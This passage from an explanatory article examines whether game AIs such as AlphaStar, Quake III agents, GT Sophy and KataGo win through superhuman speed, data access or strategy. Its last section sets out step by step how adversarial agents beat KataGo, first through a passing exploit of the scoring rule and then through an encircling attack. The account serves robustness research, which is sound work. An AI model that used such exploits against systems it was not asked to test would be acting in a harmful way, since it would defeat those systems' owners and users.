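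Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside battle, but in battle they usually peaked at 200 to 350. One won a tournament game with a peak of 215. A few battle peaks were higher, but these included useless clicks or orders to the player's base. Leaving those out, Korzekwa could not confidently say that any professional had exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 over five seconds of battle on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. Its lowest battle peak in any game was just under 500.

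The second game against MaNa shows why averages and overall peaks can mislead. MaNa averaged 270 APM to AlphaStar's 180 and peaked at 615 to its 495. But he reached his peak early, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building, which had little effect. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while choosing targets, lifting enemy units off the ground and sending its own units after MaNa's workers.

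Korzekwa acknowledged weaknesses in his method. He was not an expert player, and he decided by eye what counted as battle. His software sometimes placed events a few seconds too early or too late, which matters because each measurement covered only five seconds. His sample was small, but he chose it to include unusually fast people, which should have made AlphaStar's advantage look smaller. He concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this was harder to establish than many critics assumed.

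His figures are good evidence that AlphaStar fought faster than people can, but not that it would have lost at human speed. DeepMind could have tested this by giving the same agents a stricter speed limit and arranging more games against professionals, but it reported no such test. Irpan suspected that AlphaStar's existing strategies would falter under stricter limits, but that with enough further training, it would learn others that worked.

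### Did human habits lead to the loose limits?

Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote an early critique of the matches, suggested a reason why DeepMind had allowed such fast bursts. The website Boing Boing summarised his hypothesis, which depends on the human habit of "spam clicking", or giving unnecessary commands such as sending a unit to the same place several times:

1. AlphaStar copied spam clicking from the human games it learned from.
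2. Under a strict limit, the useless clicks used up actions that it needed elsewhere.
3. DeepMind therefore loosened the limit.
4. With more actions available, AlphaStar developed strategies that depended on superhuman bursts.

Vinyals confirmed the first step, saying that AlphaStar often repeated move commands because it had learned from people, and that its rate of effective actions was substantially lower than its total rate. He also said that early agents with very low limits "did not micro at all". He said the limits came from human statistics, and did not say that DeepMind had loosened them because of spam clicks.

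In an online discussion, *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, one reader objected that a click can't be both useless and effective. Either AlphaStar was spam clicking during its bursts, and its speed gave it less of an advantage than it appears from the numbers, or it wasn't, and spam clicking doesn't explain the bursts. The reader accepted that the hypothesis could still be right if AlphaStar stopped spam clicking after DeepMind loosened the limit. Korzekwa found no spam clicking in AlphaStar's fast battles, which is consistent with that explanation but also with a limit that was too generous from the start.

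A later experiment provides some evidence against the second step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) tested an agent that had learned only by imitation against itself under various limits on its actions. The limit they eventually chose was less than half the old one over five seconds, but it did not make the agent play worse, so an agent with human habits could cope with a much stricter limit. However, the new limit covered only "non-duplicate" actions, so repeated clicks may not have counted. If so, DeepMind had removed the problem Pietikäinen described, and the experiment can't show whether that problem had affected the earlier version.

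### The camera version's loss

On 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced the ten wins, MaNa won a live game against the version with a camera. This agent could see details only of what was on its screen and had to use actions to move its view.

MaNa used a flying transport to drop units in AlphaStar's base, picked them up when AlphaStar's army came back to defend, and returned when the army left. AlphaStar kept marching its whole army back and forth, which gave MaNa time to build a stronger one. A reader commenting on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* pointed out that a single Phoenix, a flying unit that can attack other flying units, could have shot the transport down. AlphaStar instead followed it with three Oracles, which can't attack flying units.

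Korzekwa considered three possible explanations for the loss: the agent had trouble controlling the camera, it had trained for too short a time, or AlphaStar had always had this weakness and MaNa had only now found it. He thought the first two more likely. The agent seemed less willing than its predecessors to divide its army, which would fit with it no longer being able to watch two places at once. It had also trained for only seven days. In DeepMind's league, agents trained for as long as those that played TLO had lost 94 percent of their games against the agents that later beat MaNa.

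But DeepMind's own ratings make the lack of training a less convincing explanation. The camera version trained against the existing league, so it faced strong opponents from the start. After a week its estimated rating was above 7,000, while the agents that beat MaNa in December were rated nearly 7,000. If these figures are right, the camera version was at least as good at beating other agents as the December agents were.

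The third explanation therefore deserves more weight than Korzekwa gave it. League ratings measure how well an agent plays against other agents, and none of those agents may have learned to harass a base in this way. MaNa also knew more than before, because he had played five games against AlphaStar and watched recordings of all ten. He said AlphaStar's biggest advantage in December had been that he didn't know what to expect. Silver said it was hard to tell whether the camera, the training or something else was responsible.

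DeepMind reported no change to the action limits for this version of AlphaStar, so neither its high rating nor its loss shows how much bursts of speed contributed to the earlier wins. DeepMind's claim that superior decisions explained those wins went well beyond this evidence.

### A camera and 22 actions in five seconds

In July 2019, DeepMind and Blizzard announced that a new version of AlphaStar would play anonymously on Battle.net, the game's online service, against European players who had agreed to take part. The constraints were meant to ensure that it was, in Scientific American's words, "truly out-thinking and not just out-clicking" its opponents.

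The new version used a camera and could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, down from 50. Moving the camera counted as an action. The limit averages 264 actions per minute, but all 22 actions could still have come within one second, a momentary rate of 1,320 per minute. Blizzard also mentioned a per-second limit, but the paper gives no figure for one.

There were two sources of delay. AlphaStar needed about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and carry out an action. It also decided in advance when to look at the game again, and these gaps averaged 370 milliseconds. If the gaps were all equal and events happened at random moments, the average reaction time would be

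110 + 370/2 = 295 milliseconds

Uneven gaps between AlphaStar's looks at the game would make its average reaction time longer, and some gaps lasted several seconds. But AlphaStar could choose to look more often during a battle, so it may have reacted faster when speed mattered most.

DeepMind trained separate agents for the three races over 44 days. They could play against any race, and did so on four maps. Each of the final agents played 30 games. The table shows their ratings and wins, along with an estimate of how they would do against TLO, whose own rating on Battle.net was about 6,336. The estimate uses a formula from the paper:

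chance of winning ≈ Φ((own rating − opponent's rating) / 568)

Φ converts a difference in ratings into a probability, using the bell curve. A difference of zero gives 50 percent.

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won out of 30 | TLO's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 | 54% |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 | 69% |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 | 81% |

All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and ranked above 99.8 percent of about 90,000 active players in Europe. This is strong evidence of skill under much tighter restrictions. But the formula makes TLO the favourite against all three, whereas he lost every game in December. The difference doesn't show how much the old advantages helped, because TLO was not playing his usual race in December, and the earlier agents had to master only one map and one match-up.

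AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net did not know whom they were playing and rarely had a chance to study AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly measure whether someone could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly, as MaNa may have done in January. Korzekwa watched recordings of games that players believed were against the new version. He saw it trap itself in its own base with badly placed buildings, crowd its army into dangerous passages and persist with failing plans.

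### Why AlphaStar's APM is hard to compare with a person's

Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar's peak speeds were substantially lower than human players'. The table combines their figures for total and effective APM, as counted by the game. Effective APM leaves out actions the game treats as redundant.

| Race | Player | Average APM | Average effective APM | Effective share | Highest effective APM |
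|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 200 | 183 | 92% | 571 |
| Terran | People | 260 | 174 | 67% | 873 |
| Protoss | AlphaStar | 205 | 187 | 91% | 587 |
| Protoss | People | 234 | 165 | 71% | 1,814 |
| Zerg | AlphaStar | 259 | 211 | 81% | 823 |
| Zerg | People | 317 | 205 | 65% | 4,166 |

AlphaStar took fewer actions than people did with every race, but slightly more effective ones, because people wasted about a third of theirs.

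The human maximums are a poor standard because a player can reach them by holding down a key that repeats an order, for example to turn many Zerg larvae into soldiers. Nobody gives 4,166 separate commands a minute, or almost 70 a second. Korzekwa notes that a suitably adjusted keyboard can repeat a key more than 100 times a second. AlphaStar could therefore peak well below the human maximums and still fight faster than any human.

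AlphaStar's limit and the game's APM counter also count actions differently. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* article (October 2019) explains that one of the agent's actions could include selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target. The game counts this as up to three actions, so the limit of 264 actions per minute could appear as 792 APM, or more if repeated commands were exempt. Camera movements counted towards AlphaStar's limit but not towards its APM.

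Even an exact count of actions would not measure their precision. Vinyals and colleagues point out that a computer can switch between completely different actions from one moment to the next without losing accuracy, which a person with a mouse can't do. Korzekwa's check of the online games is more informative than the table because he looked at what AlphaStar was doing when it was fastest. Its peaks reached no more than 380 APM, and the highest peak did not occur in battle. He examined these games less thoroughly than the earlier ones, but the superhuman bursts seem to be gone.

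### Training at other speeds

DeepMind also trained agents under several speed limits. This is one of the few tests of speed in any game that retrained the agents. To save time, DeepMind used a single map, only Protoss against Protoss games, and much shorter training. It rated each agent through thousands of games against a fixed set of other agents. The last column shows each agent's chance of beating the agent with the normal limit, calculated with the paper's rating formula.

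| Limit compared with the normal one | Actions per 5 seconds | Rating | Estimated chance against the normal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 27% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 42% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 50% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | – |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 42% |
| No limit | No limit | 1,392 | 41% |

Halving the limit made almost no difference. Even the agent with a tenth of the usual limit, about 26 actions per minute, did much better than the game's strongest standard computer opponent, which had a rating of 603. So most of the skill in this experiment did not depend on AlphaStar's full speed.

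The lower ratings above the normal limit are more surprising. An agent without a limit can still act less often, so extra speed should never make the best possible play worse. The lower ratings must therefore come from what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that training may have refined the faster agents' micro at the expense of learning a range of strategies. They give only one rating for each limit, so some of the difference may also be chance variation between training runs.

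TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, had seen something similar. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he described AlphaStar's play before the new limits as "a little bit degenerate". The agent often favoured a single type of unit and won with one perfectly executed attack. Soon after DeepMind tightened the limits, he noticed a wider range of strategies.

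The experiment shows that a loose limit can make an agent worse by leading it towards a narrow style of play. If TLO's account is right, this was already happening in the version that beat him. Speed may still have helped the December agents, because they played under different conditions. They had trained for up to two weeks and faced people, whereas the agents with looser limits in the experiment had trained only briefly and played other programs. The December agents could also see the whole visible map, which made it easier to use many actions at once.

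There is much less evidence about the camera. DeepMind compared two agents trained only by imitation, without league training. Against the same computer opponent, the agent with a camera won 87 percent of its games and the one without won 96 percent, so the camera roughly tripled the loss rate, from 4 to 13 percent. The effect on the final AlphaStar could have been larger, because this opponent was far weaker than a professional, or smaller, because an agent might learn to use the camera better with practice.

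### Advantages that remained

AlphaStar still received its information as numbers. The appendix to Vinyals and colleagues' manuscript lists several things that AlphaStar could read directly but a person has to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades, the time until a unit can attack again, and whether units are hidden behind others. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar might be able to tell that it had 32 units against 31, but he considered such close cases rare and thought people were good at judging them by intuition.

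The camera was also less restrictive than some public descriptions suggested. Blizzard said AlphaStar could move units only to places within its view, and Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun it could not act outside its view at all. But according to the paper, only certain actions, such as placing buildings, had to be within the view. AlphaStar could select any group of its units wherever they were, while people have to assign groups to keys in advance. It could also choose destinations outside its view more accurately than a person using the small overview map, although within its view it was less accurate than a person with a mouse. Vinyals estimated its precision at about half the width of a medium-sized unit.

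Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar did not appear to exploit these extra abilities, because it had learned from people who did not have them. They base this on TLO's opinion that the games felt "very fair", not on an experiment. His view carries some weight, since he had played against both versions and knew the game far better than the researchers, but he had also helped to design the limits. MaNa also thought the new restrictions made for compelling games, and said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

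## Slowing agents to human speed: Quake III, Gran Turismo and a proposed League of Legends match

DeepMind measured the effect of AlphaStar's speed limits only in games between programs. But for the shooting game Quake III Arena, it trained new agents with a human-like delay and had people play against them.

The agents played Capture the Flag. Each team has a flag at its base, and a player scores by carrying the other team's flag home while their own is still there. Players can also shoot, or "tag", an opponent, who drops any flag they are carrying and reappears at their own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The map changed from game to game, so the agents could not memorise it.

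Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, gave their agents the picture on the screen and no direct access to game data. In some ways this interface was worse than a person's. The agents received an image of 84 by 84 pixels 15 times a second and could turn only by fixed amounts, while people had a sharper picture, 60 frames a second and finer control. This may be why people made 17 percent of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5 percent for the agents.

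The agents still won easily. In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of first-person games, teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a team-mate, and then only about 5 percent of the time.

### Handicapping the Quake agents

At short range, the agents were much quicker and more accurate than people.

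| Measure | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to an attempted tag | 258 ms | 559 ms |
| Average time from an opponent's appearance to a successful tag | 233 ms | 627 ms |
| Attempted tags that hit | 80% | 48% |

The times include turning and aiming as well as reacting. A person who reacts in 250 milliseconds in a laboratory can easily need twice as long to hit a moving opponent.

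Jaderberg and colleagues ran a switch-off test for accuracy. Without retraining the agents, they had the software ignore some of the successful tags. To bring the agents down to the human level, it would have to ignore 40 percent of them:

80% × (1 − 0.4) = 48%

The handicapped agents played against Quake's built-in computer players at a medium setting. They won almost every game at full accuracy, and still won about 90 percent at 40 percent accuracy, which is below the human level. With accuracy similar to a person's, they won more often than people did against the same opponents, but their average margin in flags was about the same as people's, so the handicap removed their lead by that measure.

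In a similar switch-off test for speed, the software ignored some attempts to tag, so the agents took longer on average to succeed. Their win rate did not change until their average tagging time passed 375 milliseconds, and it fell to 85 percent at 448. This is limited evidence because people averaged 627 milliseconds, so the test never slowed the agents to human speed. It also slowed only tagging, and the agents could still turn, dodge and chase as quickly as before.

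The agents had no chance to adapt in either test, so Jaderberg and colleagues treat the results as a lower bound on how well agents could play under these handicaps.

### Training with a delay

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes new agents that trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds before they received each image, which is four images at 15 a second. If this delay simply added to the 258 milliseconds the original agents took to attempt a tag, the new agents would have taken about 525 milliseconds, close to the human average of 559.

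People still lost most of their games against the delayed agents:

| Human players | Games won against delayed agents |
|---|---|
| Intermediate players | 12% |
| Strong players | 21% |
| Professional games testers | 30% |

The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did, but they captured, picked up and recovered more flags. This is good evidence that they did not win by tagging more. Their advantage probably came from where they went and how they worked together.

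The testers' results also suggest that the delay made only a modest difference. The testers, who were looking for weaknesses in the agents, had won 25 percent of games on changing maps against the original agents and drawn another 6 percent. Their win rate rose to 30 percent against the delayed agents, although the two sets of games may have differed in other ways.

The delay did not limit the agents' precision once they had decided to act, and they did not get tired. They also had far more practice than the human players. In the 2018 experiments, each agent trained on about 450,000 five-minute games, or more than four years of continuous play. The people in the tournament had played other first-person games, but they got only two warm-up games before the seven that counted.

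People could make up some of this difference if the conditions stayed the same. When the two testers played the original agents repeatedly on a single map, they worked out the agents' usual routes, drew diagrams and coordinated their own runs to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently. They found no such strategy when the map changed every game. Slowing the agents or reducing their accuracy would not have revealed this weakness.

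### Gran Turismo Sophy

Quick reactions are less important on an empty racetrack, where each corner is always in the same place. Sony's research division, Sony AI, trained an agent called GT Sophy to play Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game for the PlayStation 4. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) lists the agent's advantages and disadvantages in unusual detail.

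GT Sophy received a map of the track instead of a picture. The map gave 60 points along each edge and 60 along the centre line, covering roughly the next six seconds of driving. At 200 kilometres per hour, that is 333 metres of road with a point every 5.6 metres. The map included parts of bends that a driver could not yet see. GT Sophy also received the load on each tyre, how far each tyre was slipping, and the exact position, speed and acceleration of nearby cars. It had equally good information about cars behind it, while a person has to check the mirrors or look round.

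People had some advantages too. They could see the kerbs and the surface beyond the track's edge, which GT Sophy could detect only by driving on them. They could also change gear and adjust the traction control.

GT Sophy chose its steering and its acceleration or braking ten times a second. It took 23 to 30 milliseconds to exchange data with the game and choose an action. The next decision would come an average of 50 milliseconds after an event, so the average reaction time would be about 75 to 80 milliseconds. Wurman and colleagues cite 200 to 250 milliseconds for professional athletes.

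In July 2021, three leading players tried to beat GT Sophy's time for a single lap on an empty track. They could watch a "ghost" of its car as they drove.

| Track | Player | Player's best lap | GT Sophy's lap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s | 1.547 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s | 0.217 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s | 1.808 s |

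To test the effect of reaction time, Sony then trained new agents at Maggiore with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, using the same method and type of network. All three achieved what Wurman and colleagues call a superhuman lap time.

Maggiore was a demanding choice because GT Sophy had its smallest lead there. Gallo later improved to 114.181 seconds, slightly faster than the lap that had beaten him. Wurman and colleagues do not give a lap time for each delay, so the 250-millisecond delay could have removed anything from almost none of the lead to most of it. They also do not say how consistently the delayed agents beat the human record.

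The result is still plausible. A car at 200 kilometres per hour travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, but an agent that knows the track and its own recent speed can learn to allow for this. In Melee, where an opponent may do something unexpected during the delay, agents with a similar delay needed an extra network to predict the game.

Racing against other cars is more like Melee in this respect. A driver ahead may brake early or block a pass, and even a small bump can make a car spin. According to Nature's *Peer Review File*, a referee asked how GT Sophy would perform with a delay of 250 milliseconds. The researchers added the experiment at Maggiore but confirmed that GT Sophy had no added delay when it raced people. They argued that people's smooth steering, which the game reads 60 times a second, offset any advantage from faster reactions.

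That argument is weak because the limit of ten decisions a second was not much of a handicap. Sony had tested rates from 5 to 60 a second and found no substantial gain above ten. Another referee, J. Christian Gerdes, who works on automated race cars, similarly wrote that there is no value in very rapid steering movements because cars filter them out. He thought a program with instant reactions and exact data should be expected to beat people in time trials.

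Fast reactions and exact data were not enough to win races, however. In July 2021, four copies of GT Sophy lost a team event to four of Japan's best players by 86 points to 70. In October they won the rematch by 104 to 52. In between, Sony enlarged the network, improved the training and provided better opponents to practise against. GT Sophy had much the same interface in both events, so the improvement came mostly from what it had learned. It is unknown whether it would still have won with human reactions.

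Gerdes suggested racing people against earlier versions of GT Sophy with lap times similar to theirs, which would be a useful way to separate passing skill from speed. The researchers replied that running many tests with top drivers was difficult. Instead, they counted overtaking moves in 100 races between two versions of the agent, which passed each other at many points on the track. This is evidence of varied passing skills, but both versions had exact data about the cars around them.

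GT Sophy also kept its map, its exact control and its practice in the Maggiore test. It trained for more than 45,000 driving hours in time trials, or five years of nonstop driving. Its average lap at Maggiore was about as fast as the best lap by any of more than 17,700 players. GT Sophy could routinely drive the kind of nearly perfect lap that a person may manage once after many attempts.

### Driving from camera images

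Several later projects at Sony tested whether an agent needed the map, and the first results suggested that it might. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Imamura, Seno and Kawamoto replaced part of the usual data with information from the game's screen. Their agent placed in the top 10 percent of about 28,000 players, well short of a record.

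*A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results in the next game in the series, Gran Turismo 7. The agent saw a forward view of the track, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. It also received 17 numbers about its own car, including its exact speed, acceleration and recent steering, but no map.

Training still used the map. The method trains an "actor" network, which drives, alongside a "critic" network, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The critic received the shape of the track, and its estimates helped the actor improve. Once training ended, the actor drove without the critic or the map.

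Vasco and colleagues trained five agents for each of three combinations of track and car, and had each agent drive 100 laps. They compared these laps with the fastest lap driven by any of more than 130,000 players.

| Track | Laps faster than the best human lap |
|---|---|
| Monza | 94.0% |
| Tokyo Expressway | 99.8% |
| Spa-Francorchamps | 100% |

The lap times were also comparable to those of a version of GT Sophy trained for the new game with its usual map. This retraining test is strong evidence that an agent does not need a map while driving alone. It is weaker evidence that the agent could have learned without one. When the researchers gave the critic images instead of the track's shape, one of five training runs failed to learn any meaningful driving.

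The earlier agent's lower ranking was therefore probably a limitation of the training method and not of images themselves.

The camera version kept other advantages. It received exact measurements of its car's movement, which a player has to judge from the screen, the sound and the feel of the controls. It also had no human-like delay. In the main setup the game paused for each decision, although the agent still set superhuman times when the game ran continuously. Sony's test with a 250-millisecond delay used the version with a map, so the two experiments do not establish that an agent could succeed with the camera view and the delay together.

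Losing information also matters less on an empty track, because there are no cars behind the driver. Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) extended the method to races with opponents in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*. They gave the actor a form of memory to keep track of the circuit and of cars that had left its view, while the critic again had full information during training. The agent consistently beat the game's built-in drivers, but these are relatively slow, so the result does not establish the "champion-level" performance that Lee and colleagues claim.

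### The terms for Grok 5

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match that would restrict what an agent sees and how fast it acts. Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, would play a top human team at League of Legends, a game for two teams of five that closely resembles Dota 2. It would have to watch the monitor through a camera, and it could not react or click faster than a person. It is unclear whether the match has taken place, but its terms can be assessed either way.

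The camera would remove the largest advantage OpenAI Five had in Dota 2, its direct access to the game's data. Grok 5 would have to recognise units and their health on a crowded screen and move its view to see other parts of the map in detail. The camera is also a stricter condition than the Quake and Gran Turismo experiments set, because their agents received images directly from the software.

Even with a camera, Grok 5 would not see as a person does. People see sharply only near the point they are looking at, so a player watching a fight can miss a small movement on the overview map. A camera records the whole screen at once. If Grok 5 can process the whole image equally well, it could respond to an event in any corner as quickly as to one in the centre.

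The limit on reactions would need a precise definition, because it could mean a delay before Grok 5 receives each image, as in the Quake retraining test, or a minimum time between an event and a click. The difference is large. People in the Quake tournament took 559 milliseconds on average to attempt a tag. An agent that always aimed and clicked after 250 milliseconds would keep to a typical human reaction time but act more than twice as fast as they did. Professional players are probably quicker than those participants, but they also have to recognise what has happened, choose a response and move the mouse.

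Similarly, the click limit would have to apply over very short periods as well as on average to prevent bursts like AlphaStar's.

Neither limit covers accuracy. League of Legends players aim many of their abilities with a mouse and sometimes miss. If Grok 5 sent its clicks to the game as coordinates, it could hit the intended point every time. The Quake agents' hit rate of 80 percent, compared with 48 percent for people, shows that precision can be a large advantage by itself. xAI could reduce this advantage by adding human-like errors to the clicks or by having a robot move a real mouse.

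The terms also don't specify how the five players on Grok's side would communicate. Five separate copies, each with its own camera and limited to the kind of messages human team-mates exchange, would face roughly the same coordination problem as people. A single model controlling all five characters would not have that problem, even if each character reacted and clicked at human speed.

Practice would remain unequal too, because the terms do not limit training. A longer match could partly compensate for this. The Quake testers needed six hours to find a winning strategy on one map, so a team that played Grok 5 only a few times might lose to a style of play it could have learned to beat with more games.

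If xAI trained Grok 5 under these limits from the start, a win would be good evidence that an agent can beat professionals without superhuman reactions or direct access to game data. It would not show how much those advantages help in League of Legends, because measuring that would require a second version trained without the limits.

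## Go: winning through a scoring rule

Go players take turns and both see the whole board, so limits on reactions and clicks would make no difference. But Go programs still depend on the rule for scoring a finished game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that used this rule to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, even though a novice could beat the agent.

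### How a game of Go ends

Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The aim is to control more of the board than the opponent. A player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row.

By then some stones are usually "dead", meaning their owner could not save them if the opponent tried to capture them. People rarely play out these captures. Instead, the players agree which stones are dead, remove them and count. If they disagree, they play on until the position is clear or ask a referee.

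That agreement is hard to automate, so computer Go commonly uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which require no judgement. A player scores one for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point in an area that touches only their stones. An empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. Dead stones count like any others, so a player has to capture them before the game ends to remove them from the score.

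In an invented position on a small 9-by-9 board, Black has walled off a corner of 16 empty points with 9 stones. White has 17 stones and controls the rest of the board, a single area with 36 empty points and three dead black stones. White also gets 6.5 points as compensation for moving second.

| Scoring | Black | White | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after removing the dead stones | 9 + 16 = 25 | 17 + 36 + 3 + 6.5 = 62.5 | White wins by 37.5 |
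| Tromp-Taylor | 9 + 16 + 3 = 28 | 17 + 6.5 = 23.5 | Black wins by 4.5 |

The dead stones are worth only three points to Black, but White loses 39 because of them. White could have captured them first without losing any points, because each stone White adds fills an empty point that would have counted for White anyway.

### The passing attack

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network plays like a weak professional without search, and that KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits.

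KataGo learned through self-play. Wang and colleagues trained their agent, the adversary, only against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It could make only legal moves, but it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary learned to win as follows:

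1. It secures a small territory in one corner and lets KataGo take the rest of the board.
2. It places stones in KataGo's area that KataGo could easily capture.
3. KataGo's network rates the game as won, and KataGo passes without capturing them.
4. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. It gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for the empty points around the stray stones.

The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says KataGo's confidence is right "in a way", since it could capture most of those stones and win decisively. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. Its network predicted a win by about 134 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

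Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games. With a search of 8 visits, it lost 15 percent of games, but 88 percent when the adversary used a slower method that also simulated KataGo's search. With 16 visits, it lost 8 percent even against the slower method. The first version of the paper reported that the adversary won 54 percent of games against KataGo with 64 visits, which would put KataGo close to superhuman play. The lower figures are a better guide because they come from a later test with settings more like those of real matches.

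Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary with its exploit disabled, by stopping KataGo from passing while it still had legal moves outside territory that was completely safe. The same adversary then lost all 1,600 games. It had no other way to win, and one of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it overwhelmingly.

### The dispute over the rules

Many people objected that the adversary had won on a technicality. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one reader pointed out that KataGo would have won the published games under any rules that people use. Its developers made it for human players, who would be annoyed if it captured every dead stone. Another reader said he could just as well declare that five in a row wins and then beat KataGo at that.

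One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the rules of the experiment. KataGo trains under many rule sets, and its network receives the current rules as input. Wang and colleagues say the set they chose was at least as common in training as any other. They had turned off KataGo's option to pass earlier against people.

These rules differ from plain Tromp-Taylor in one respect that caused much confusion. They remove dead stones from an area if the stones around it are so secure that the opponent could never capture them, even if their owner passed for the rest of the game. KataGo's stones in the published games were not that secure, so it would have lost those games in training too. Some readers had thought KataGo relied on this exception, and one of them later withdrew the objection.

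KataGo's behaviour with more search also supports the researchers. A little search is enough for it to find that passing loses. If it had been playing to win under human rules, searching further would have given it no reason to stop passing. The pass was therefore a mistake under the rules KataGo was playing by, unlike the blinking platforms in Q*bert, which were a malfunction in the game itself.

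This reply does not address a narrower objection, that people almost always use KataGo with search, which checks the moves the network suggests. David Wu, KataGo's creator, reportedly tried to reproduce the attack and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped the losing passes. Another reader argued that self-play probably produces few positions with so many stray stones, and that training KataGo to handle them might make it weaker elsewhere.

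The first attack therefore showed that a professional-level network could badly misjudge when to stop playing, but not that anyone could beat KataGo in a fight over stones, or that the weakness mattered at the strength people normally use.

### The encircling attack

Wang and colleagues then trained new adversaries against KataGo with the ban on early passing in place. This resembles a retraining test, because the new agents could not learn to win by the old method.

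One adversary exploited the ban on passing. In Go positions called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. KataGo could no longer pass, so it had to play there. In one example, the normal KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the version with the ban would have lost by 25.5. This adversary lost to the normal KataGo.

Another adversary found a much more serious weakness, which did not depend on passing:

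1. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and its own stones join up to form a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and the adversary captures it.

In one game that the researchers analysed, the adversary started the inner group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could still have saved its ring, and won by a huge margin, just before move 189. The researchers think someone with only a few months' experience might have found the saving move. Wu hypothesises that information travels round the ring inside the network, which can't detect when that information has come back to the same place. The network may then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

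Search gave much less protection than before. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that at 4,096 visits, well into the superhuman range, the adversary won 97.3 percent of games against the normal KataGo and 95.7 percent against the version with the ban. Even at ten million visits, the adversary won about three quarters of its games. It had learned to set its traps further ahead, so KataGo had to search deeper to detect the capture. The researchers gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five losing positions from games at a million visits, and it still chose a losing move every time.

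This adversary was also a weak player. The Go novice beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It took far more computing power to train than the first one, about 14 percent of what KataGo used, although an earlier version trained with about half as much won 94 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based bot, then the strongest available on the server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are extra stones on the board at the start.

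The objection doesn't apply to the second attack, because the adversary wins by capturing stones. The winner would be the same whether a referee, a human opponent or a Tromp-Taylor program scored the game, and KataGo resigned several of its games against Pelrine. Neither a ban on early passing nor any practical amount of search prevents the attack. Pelrine's wins also show that a player can beat KataGo without consulting its network during the game. The paper's title changed accordingly, from "Professional-Level" to "Superhuman" Go AIs.

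The setup still helped the adversary find the weakness by letting it play about a million training games against opponents that never learned from their defeats. OpenAI Five likewise could not learn during its public games. A human champion would probably have stopped falling for the trick after a few losses.

### Training KataGo to resist

In December 2022 Wu began running a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions with threatened rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo when KataGo used search. But after further training against the new version, the adversary won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

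In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was Wu's continuing work on KataGo. For the second, they started with the 2022 network and ran nine rounds of training, each time training an adversary against KataGo and then KataGo against the adversary. For the third, they tested whether KataGo's design caused the weakness by training a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's can.

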